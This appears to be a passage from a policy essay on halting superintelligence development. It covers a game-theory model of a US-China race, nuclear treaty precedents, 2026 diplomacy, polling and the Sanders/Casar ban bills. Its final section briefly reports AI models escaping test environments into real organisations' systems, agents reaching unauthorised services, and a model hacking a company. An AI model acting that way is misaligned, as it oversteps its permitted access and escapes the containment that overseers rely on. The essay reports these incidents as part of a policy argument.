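Each state then has two thresholds. If *p* now stands for its own chance of winning when both make the same choice, it should pause alongside a pausing rival when

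*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *p*)(1 − exp(−*B*)) / 0.15 − 1

and it should pause even though its rival is racing when

*C* ≥ 0.85 × *W*(1 − *p*)(exp(*B*) − 1) / 0.15 − 1

The second threshold is usually much higher, because a state that pauses alone will probably lose and still face the risk that its rival creates. Together, the thresholds of the two states produce four possible outcomes. Both may race, or both may pause. There may be a trust problem, in which each would pause if it were sure of the other and race if it were not. Or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. The table applies the formulas to a contest in which the winner takes all and σ is 0.1, one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot. It gives the values of *C* that lead to each outcome:

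| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Trust problem | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A leader with a large advantage can pause because it will probably win anyway, but pausing gives the laggard an opening. A smaller prize makes it easier for states to pause. If *W* falls to 0.7 and the two states are level, both race only when *C* is below 0.8, and both are sure to pause once it passes 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty has a similar effect because racing is then less likely to determine who wins.

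### A simplified case

In a simplified case, two states are level, the winner takes all, and a state that races against a pausing rival is certain to win. A safe win is worth 1, losing safely to the rival is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses has an 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. Racing is therefore better only if *C* is below about 2.3, meaning that the government thinks extinction is less than about 2.3 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Many governments would surely think extinction is worse than that.

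In this case, fear of catastrophe can make a mutual pause stable, but it cannot by itself start one. If the rival is already racing, a state that pauses is certain to lose and still faces the 15% risk, so pausing is worth −0.15*C*. If it races too, it faces the same risk but has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Racing is better by 0.425, however bad the catastrophe would be.

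The result also depends on how likely each government thinks a catastrophe is. With a 5% risk instead of 15%, the limit rises from 2.3 to 9 times the prize. At 50%, racing against a pausing rival never pays. Supporters of a ban rely on this effect of the risk estimate. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion site for *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that people who expect a country to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. Leaders who thought that building a superintelligence was suicide, it argues, would want a treaty for their own sake. That is right about leaders who hold this belief, but an agreement also has to last when some leaders interpret the evidence differently, and the evidence allows a wide range of interpretations.

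### What the model leaves out

A pause in this model is temporary, unlike a permanent ban. Even when both states pause, one of them eventually builds a superintelligence safely and wins, so a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each. A lasting ban would leave both with the world as it is, and the model assigns no value to that outcome. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk, and that a second racer adds none, because only the winner's safety counts. The 15% figure comes from surveys in which AI researchers estimated the chance of very bad outcomes, and nobody has measured how much of that risk racing creates.

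Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model. It has only two states, and adding a third would probably make a pause harder. Each state is a single decision-maker that chooses once, cannot react to the other, and has no option for pacing. The model also leaves out whether anyone could verify a pause.

A Flemish public research fund paid for the work, and two of the seven authors, including Aguirre, have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Those ties don't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but they are a reason to be more sceptical of the paper's other claim, that governments increasingly fear a loss of control and a pause may therefore be closer than people assume. The evidence for this includes the institute's own open letter and polling, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The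 paper does not mention that President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and it offers little evidence about opinion in China. The model refutes the claim that racing must always be in a state's interest, but it does not show that the United States and China are in a position where both would stop.

Lifland proposes a solution to the trust problem. The United States would pause its AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Unlike the model, this plan lets a country watch its rival and respond. In a pause of two or three months, the United States would lose part of its lead but might learn a good deal about Chinese intentions. The plan would work less well if American intelligence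 could not tell whether China had stopped, or if Chinese leaders took the pause for a trick or a sign of weakness.

### The non-proliferation treaty's record

Supporters of a ban point out that most countries have given up the right to build nuclear weapons, and opponents point to those that built them anyway. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* counts five recognised nuclear states when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force and four more since. Israel, one of the four, had probably built its first weapons by 1967, before the treaty existed. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa also built six bombs, but it dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

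Israel, India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons but never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not violate it. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty and later tested a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal three years before the test. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, and more than 180 have promised not to acquire them.

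Free Beacon credits American power with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that most American allies didn't build them because they expected the United States to defend them, and that many South Koreans now want a bomb because they are less sure of that protection. The history partly supports this. South Korea dropped a secret weapons programme in the 1970s under heavy American pressure. But Sweden, which belonged to no alliance, also gave up an advanced programme. Argentina and Brazil were rivals without an American nuclear guarantee, and since 1991 they have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency.

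Inspections have a mixed record. Iraq belonged to the treaty but hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. In 1992, inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted, but other countries failed to stop it. Inspectors can raise an alarm, but what happens next depends on what powerful states are willing to do. Because the treaty worked alongside American protection and pressure, nobody can say exactly how much it added.

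Japan could do without a bomb because the United States had thousands and protected it, but under a ban on superintelligence no country would have one to protect others with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on building more. The treaty is therefore a reasonable precedent for persuading smaller countries to abstain once the United States and China have agreed, but a poor one for getting those two to abstain themselves.

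Cheating on an AI ban would also be more rewarding than cheating on a nuclear treaty, and easier to hide than a nuclear test. Companies didn't sell nuclear weapons to the public, so a government that renounced them gave up military power but little trade. A government that halted AI development would give up income and better products every year, and its companies would keep asking to resume. States also negotiated the nuclear treaty after Hiroshima had shown what a bomb could do, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have to come before any such demonstration.

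One difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence favours a ban. A bomb can protect its owner without being used, which is why North Korea wanted one, but a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten its builder as much as anyone else. If Anyone Builds It argues that even North Korea's leaders do not seek their own destruction, and that an alliance of frightened powers could deter a government that misunderstood the danger. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. A strike on Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so force is a credible threat mainly against countries other than the United States and China, the two that matter most.

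Free Beacon adds that a treaty would come too late for AI hacking tools, because Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable model against Taiwanese government websites. This is a strong point about misuse, but it doesn't apply to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

### What the two governments said in 2026

China was the first to announce official talks on AI. Its foreign ministry said after Trump's visit to Beijing in May that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House made no formal announcement at the time, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, more or less confirmed the agreement in interviews.

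Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York in September, shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. He said they had agreed to set up a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and to meet again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The United States had also proposed a channel for the two governments to notify each other. On the day of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", without negotiated limits, and that China agreed. Xi said at the White House that AI must always develop under human control.

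The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent saying afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. According to China's state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

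Even on Bessent's account, the agreement covers the use of AI in war and places no limit on developing it. He said American companies still had to keep their lead, and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. But the talks may help supporters of a halt, because officials with a working channel for reporting incidents could later use it to discuss something larger.

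### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Beijing has neither endorsed a halt nor clearly rejected one. When journalists asked about Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but did not address the slowdown itself (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", objecting mainly to his wish to keep restricting chip sales to China while asking for its cooperation.

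Chinese officials worry about AI, though not always about the same things as supporters of a ban. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a warning in September that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political system, spread faked videos and carry out cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). A government with these fears has more reason to control AI tightly at home than to stop building it, especially if it thinks foreign models are part of the threat.

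Chinese scholars are more hopeful about talks than about quick results. According to an article published by Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, the two countries are starting to agree that AI safety is important. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on an earlier meeting between the presidents said the benefit would come from a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue. Neither position amounts to support for a ban.

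Some observers doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. Chan, who testified to the US Congress, said Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through factories, hospitals and government services. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin rejects the idea that China would keep going if America slowed down, in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. If they are right, Beijing would lose less than Americans suppose from a ban that left existing models in use. But Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. Roussel and colleagues cite a roadmap towards superintelligence from the head of Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment.

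Chips may be the hardest part of any bargain. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States denies China advanced computing power. China could demand an end to the restrictions in exchange for a halt. If American negotiators agreed and the halt then collapsed, China would resume with better hardware and a smaller gap to close. If they refused, Chinese leaders could reasonably suspect that the halt was meant to keep them behind.

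## Why stopping is hard in domestic politics

An agreement between the United States and China would require both governments to want to stop, and campaigners have not yet persuaded either. They first tried to persuade the companies. In a letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and covered every important developer. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total eventually passed 30,000.

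None of the leading companies paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail and said OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5 anyway. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, the same month he signed.

People who wanted to restrain the companies also disagreed about the letter. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Timnit Gebru and other critics of large language models objected that the signatories worried about imaginary future minds and neglected the harm AI companies were already doing to workers and to people whose data they used.

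Some company heads have since said they would slow down if others did, and *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) collects several of these remarks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too. In February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down, on a similar condition. Companies waiting for each other have the same trust problem as rival states, but a law could solve it within one country by binding them all at once. Campaigners have therefore turned increasingly to legislators.

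### The British campaign

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposed a policy for governments and contained no requests to companies. Its early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

In Britain the campaign group ControlAI, which Miotti founded, has tried to win over legislators one at a time by briefing MPs and peers in person and helping supporters write to their own MPs. By December 2025 more than 100 of the roughly 1,500 members of the two Houses had backed its campaign. The text they supported called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, so the number doesn't show how many would vote for a ban. Alex Sobel's bill of September 2026 goes further, but bills from individual MPs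 rarely become law without government support.

The British government has had reasons not to help. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not published a bill by the end of 2025. It was also courting American technology companies, which promised £31 billion of investment in Britain that September. A year later the G20 countries, including Britain, endorsed principles that advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. Two of Trump's senior officials co-hosted the meeting.

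A British ban would also directly affect only one leading developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and its American owner could move the work abroad. Sobel's bill would therefore do more to set an example than to reduce the danger by itself.

### What the polls measure

The Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults alongside the Statement. Of those surveyed, 64% thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and its 64% combines people who would accept a licensing system with people who want a permanent ban. A YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in Britain in January 2025 separated the two ideas, and found 87% in favour of making developers prove that their systems are safe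 before release and 60% in favour of outlawing AI smarter than humans.

News organisations polled Americans about the speed of AI development in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports the broadcaster's own, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

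| Poll | Date and sample | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults | Would slowing down AI development be a good or a bad thing? | good 55%, bad 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | same | Is it more important to develop AI "safely and responsibly" or to stay ahead of the world? | safely 73%, ahead 23% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? | most would slow it but not stop it |
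| AP-NORC | published 8 October; US adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27%, 8% |

These polls are good evidence that Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and much weaker evidence that they want it to stop. Respondents to the CBS poll opposed stopping partly because of China. Nearly a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample gave no opinion on a slowdown, so a well-funded campaign on either side could still change the balance of opinion.

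The results also don't show how many people would base their vote on the issue. A voter can favour a slowdown and still choose a candidate because of prices or health care. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers, and most also wanted the government to limit environmental damage and help the economy grow. Few thought that either party was better at handling AI, and until that changes, neither can expect to win many votes by promising to stop AI.

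Opponents of a ban have much more reason to focus on it than supporters do. A company that builds frontier models would lose its most important project under a ban, so it will pay people to follow every bill. Each supporter would gain only a reduction in a risk that nobody can measure. Legislatures often favour small groups with a lot at stake over large groups whose members have other things to think about, and so far they have done the same in AI policy.

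### A halt on new data centres

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the first of two bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones. The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site, whatever its purpose, that uses more than 20 megawatts of power and has either liquid cooling or computer racks that draw very large amounts of power. This could include a new scientific supercomputer.

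The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release;
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them;
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies and create union jobs;
- the communities affected can reject a data centre.

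One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. As with California's moratorium on nuclear plants, a company could not meet these conditions by itself. Congress could meet them, or it could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. The conditions therefore show what the sponsors want in return for ending the moratorium, but they would not bind a later Congress.

The bill would let the energy secretary demand documents, inspect sites and refuse future permits to owners who didn't comply, but it contains no fines or prison terms. It would also require the United States to stop exporting chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at present would probably mean every country, including close allies.

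The moratorium is an indirect way to prevent superintelligence. It would slow progress by stopping the growth of American computing power, but companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, with better methods each year. They would not have to show that a particular model was safe before training it.

The Senate bill went to the commerce committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026).

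Local opponents have done better. By March more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums on data centres, and 12 states were considering their own, according to Sanders's office. Gizmodo notes that Microsoft and Google withdrew a proposed project in 2025 after local opposition over power, water and the strain on the grid. People can see and hear a data centre, and their council can often refuse it. But a company that loses in one county can usually build in another, so local opposition relocates more construction than it prevents.

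### A bill against superintelligence

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill suggests that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive policy, even if it fails.

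The bill would forbid superintelligence and any system with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Its pause on advanced AI would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

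Company decision-makers and other individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could forfeit its intellectual property and other assets, or face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The department could also order a dangerous system disabled or disconnected from the internet.

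The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The sponsors' first summary included systems that only match human performance. The version introduced on 23 September covers those that exceed it in most domains, according to a press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system able to overpower humanity. The newer wording is narrower, but before a prosecutor could ask a jury to imprison someone, a court would still have to decide whether a system must beat an average person or the best expert, and how to count domains.

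The list of precursors might cause problems sooner, because the ban could cover existing models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 unless the rules set a high bar for deception and for help with weapons. Casar, however, says the bill would not pause all AI.

The pause would depend heavily on the president. One who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts in the new department empty, and one who liked AI could staff the department quickly and have it write lenient rules. Writing rules for a new technology can be slow. Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in January 2019 to write rules suited to advanced reactors, and the commission finished Part 53 more than seven years later. The pause would also weaken over time. If methods improve sixfold a year, after about 15 months a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation models without exceeding the limit.

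Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' worries but declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

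The bill was still in committee in the autumn and had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill and the data-centre moratorium will both lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won heavily in the November midterm elections, so the next Congress may be more receptive to the bills. But Trump remains president until January 2029, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

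### Investment and elections

A halt would also threaten a great deal of money. Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reports that the leading companies were expected to spend at least $700 billion on AI in 2026. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them investing heavily in AI, made up about a third of the value of the main American share index, so a fall in their prices would reduce the retirement savings even of people who have never bought a technology share. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

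The economic damage from a ban would depend on what it stopped. If people could keep using existing models, companies could keep charging for them, and many data centres would stay busy. But investors have paid for the profits they expect from better models, and share prices could fall as soon as a ban looked likely. Voters would notice this loss at once but would never see the catastrophe that the ban had prevented. The potential loss also grows with each year of investment, which gives supporters of a ban a reason to act early.

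The industry has fought measures much weaker than a ban. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety testing for models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law that mainly requires disclosure.

In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its backers included Greg Brockman, who later joined Altman in proposing limits on AI's intelligence. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a rival group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is therefore divided in its lobbying, but neither group was campaigning for a ban.

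Money does not always decide the result. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although many technology companies had wanted the ban. Senators of both parties defended their states' right to legislate. That majority was easier to form than a majority for a halt would be, because its members didn't need to agree on what the state laws should contain.

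### Jobs, power bills and extinction

People who want to restrain AI have very different reasons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Los Angeles Times interviewed about the AP-NORC poll, is most worried that self-driving trucks will take his job. A ban only on superintelligence would not help him, because driving a truck doesn't require superintelligence. A law that protected truck drivers but let research continue would do just as little for someone who fears extinction.

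To unite these groups, the data-centre bill includes nearly all their demands. This makes its coalition larger and its conditions harder to meet. A member of Congress who cared only about loss of control would have to keep the moratorium until Congress had also dealt with subsidies, wages and electricity bills. The superintelligence bill has a narrower aim but offers less to people whose main concern is work or the environment.

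Sanders and Bannon have allied against data centres, as Axios notes, and both attended a conference on AI in September. Their alliance shows that opposition to the industry crosses party lines. It could still break up over the details of a law, since Sanders wants a new federal department and a share of AI profits for the public, which many on the right would reject. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Republicans were more likely to stress growth and competition with China, while Democrats were more likely to stress the environment.

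### The companies ask for a slowdown

The companies began to ask for government help in the summer of 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, of 28 July, had 1,134 signatures from their employees. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan among the signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signatories asked only for a way to slow down later, so companies could support the letter without changing their plans.

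In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him. By 20 September, 69% of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos had followed the news of these appeals.

Trump refused, telling the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". He added that America was well ahead of China and would stay there. Slightly fewer than half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China on AI was highly important, and 73% of the Reuters/Ipsos sample put safety before staying ahead. The argument for staying ahead has more influence in Washington than these polls might suggest, because a president can be blamed for losing a lead. The CBS poll also suggests that rivalry with China makes voters reluctant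 to stop completely.

Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan had negotiated nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union, and urged Trump to seek a ban with Xi. Sanders's bill would have the State Department pursue one, but the American pause would begin without waiting for China. Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry objected to this, and supporters who want both countries to stop together could reasonably object too.

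The administration has taken some action on AI. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and Trump announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports. Amodei says a White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of independent evaluators inside the company. These measures let the president choose when to intervene, and he may prefer them partly because a ban would take that choice away.

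When Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November, he gave three reasons for calling a halt "infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first reason is much weaker if China also stops. Supporters of a ban most dispute the third.

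Casar replied the same evening that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams reports that others criticised the details. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulators cannot judge models case by case when nobody knows how to determine what dangers a model will pose. They feared "regulatory capture", in which companies would carry on as before with official approval.

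David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used the same phrase against the plan, according to Axios. His camp usually complains that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Both suspicions could be justified, since a weak licensing law might exclude small competitors and still let the leading companies do what they liked. These suspicions make it hard for any company to argue for regulation, because people who dislike the industry and people who dislike regulation both distrust a company that asks for it.

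Anthropic's lobbying has added to the distrust. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's essay but pointed out that the company had promoted only one federal bill. That October draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities, and Bullock says he would welcome being proved wrong. Sanders's office makes a similar complaint about the companies' earlier promises to halt if their safeguards fell behind. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026. The best way for a company to answer such critics is to support a specific bill that would restrict it.

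### Whether an accident would change this

The AI accidents of 2026 did little damage, and they have changed political debate more than the law. OpenAI's agents reached four other public services besides Hugging Face, according to MeriTalk. Claude models escaped from third-party test environments and entered the real systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after someone had set up a test incorrectly. Sanders cited these events when he announced his bill, and ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. But by early December, Congress had passed no law to pause or license frontier AI.

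A worse accident could do more. Sanders has warned of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and the responses to nuclear accidents suggest what might follow. After Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC issued no new operating licences for nearly a year, then resumed under stricter requirements. After Chernobyl, Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and their government soon closed its plants, while France kept building. Fukushima led Germany to give up nuclear power, which its government could do by restoring an earlier phase-out law. The same accident can therefore lead to a halt, new rules or almost no change, depending largely on what a country's politicians and voters already wanted.

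Having a bill already drafted also helps. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill on medicines was struggling in Congress until news of thalidomide reached the American public in 1962. Congress then passed it within months, requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked. But it dropped Kefauver's main proposals for lowering drug prices, which the scandal had done nothing to support. The Sanders and Casar bill could be useful in the same way after an AI disaster, but Congress might again keep only the parts that responded to the disaster.

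The political response to an AI disaster could be something other than a ban. After a nuclear accident, investigators can usually tell which reactor failed and who owned it. But if criminals or a foreign state used AI to shut down a power grid, many politicians would want tighter controls on AI companies' customers and stronger American AI for defence. An accident in which a company plainly lost control of its own system would make a better case for stopping.

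Legislators would also be writing the law in a hurry. They would have no time to prepare substitutes for any AI improvements that hospitals and businesses were counting on, just as Japan had no time to prepare substitutes for nuclear power after Fukushima. They would have to set the conditions for lifting the ban while the public was still frightened.
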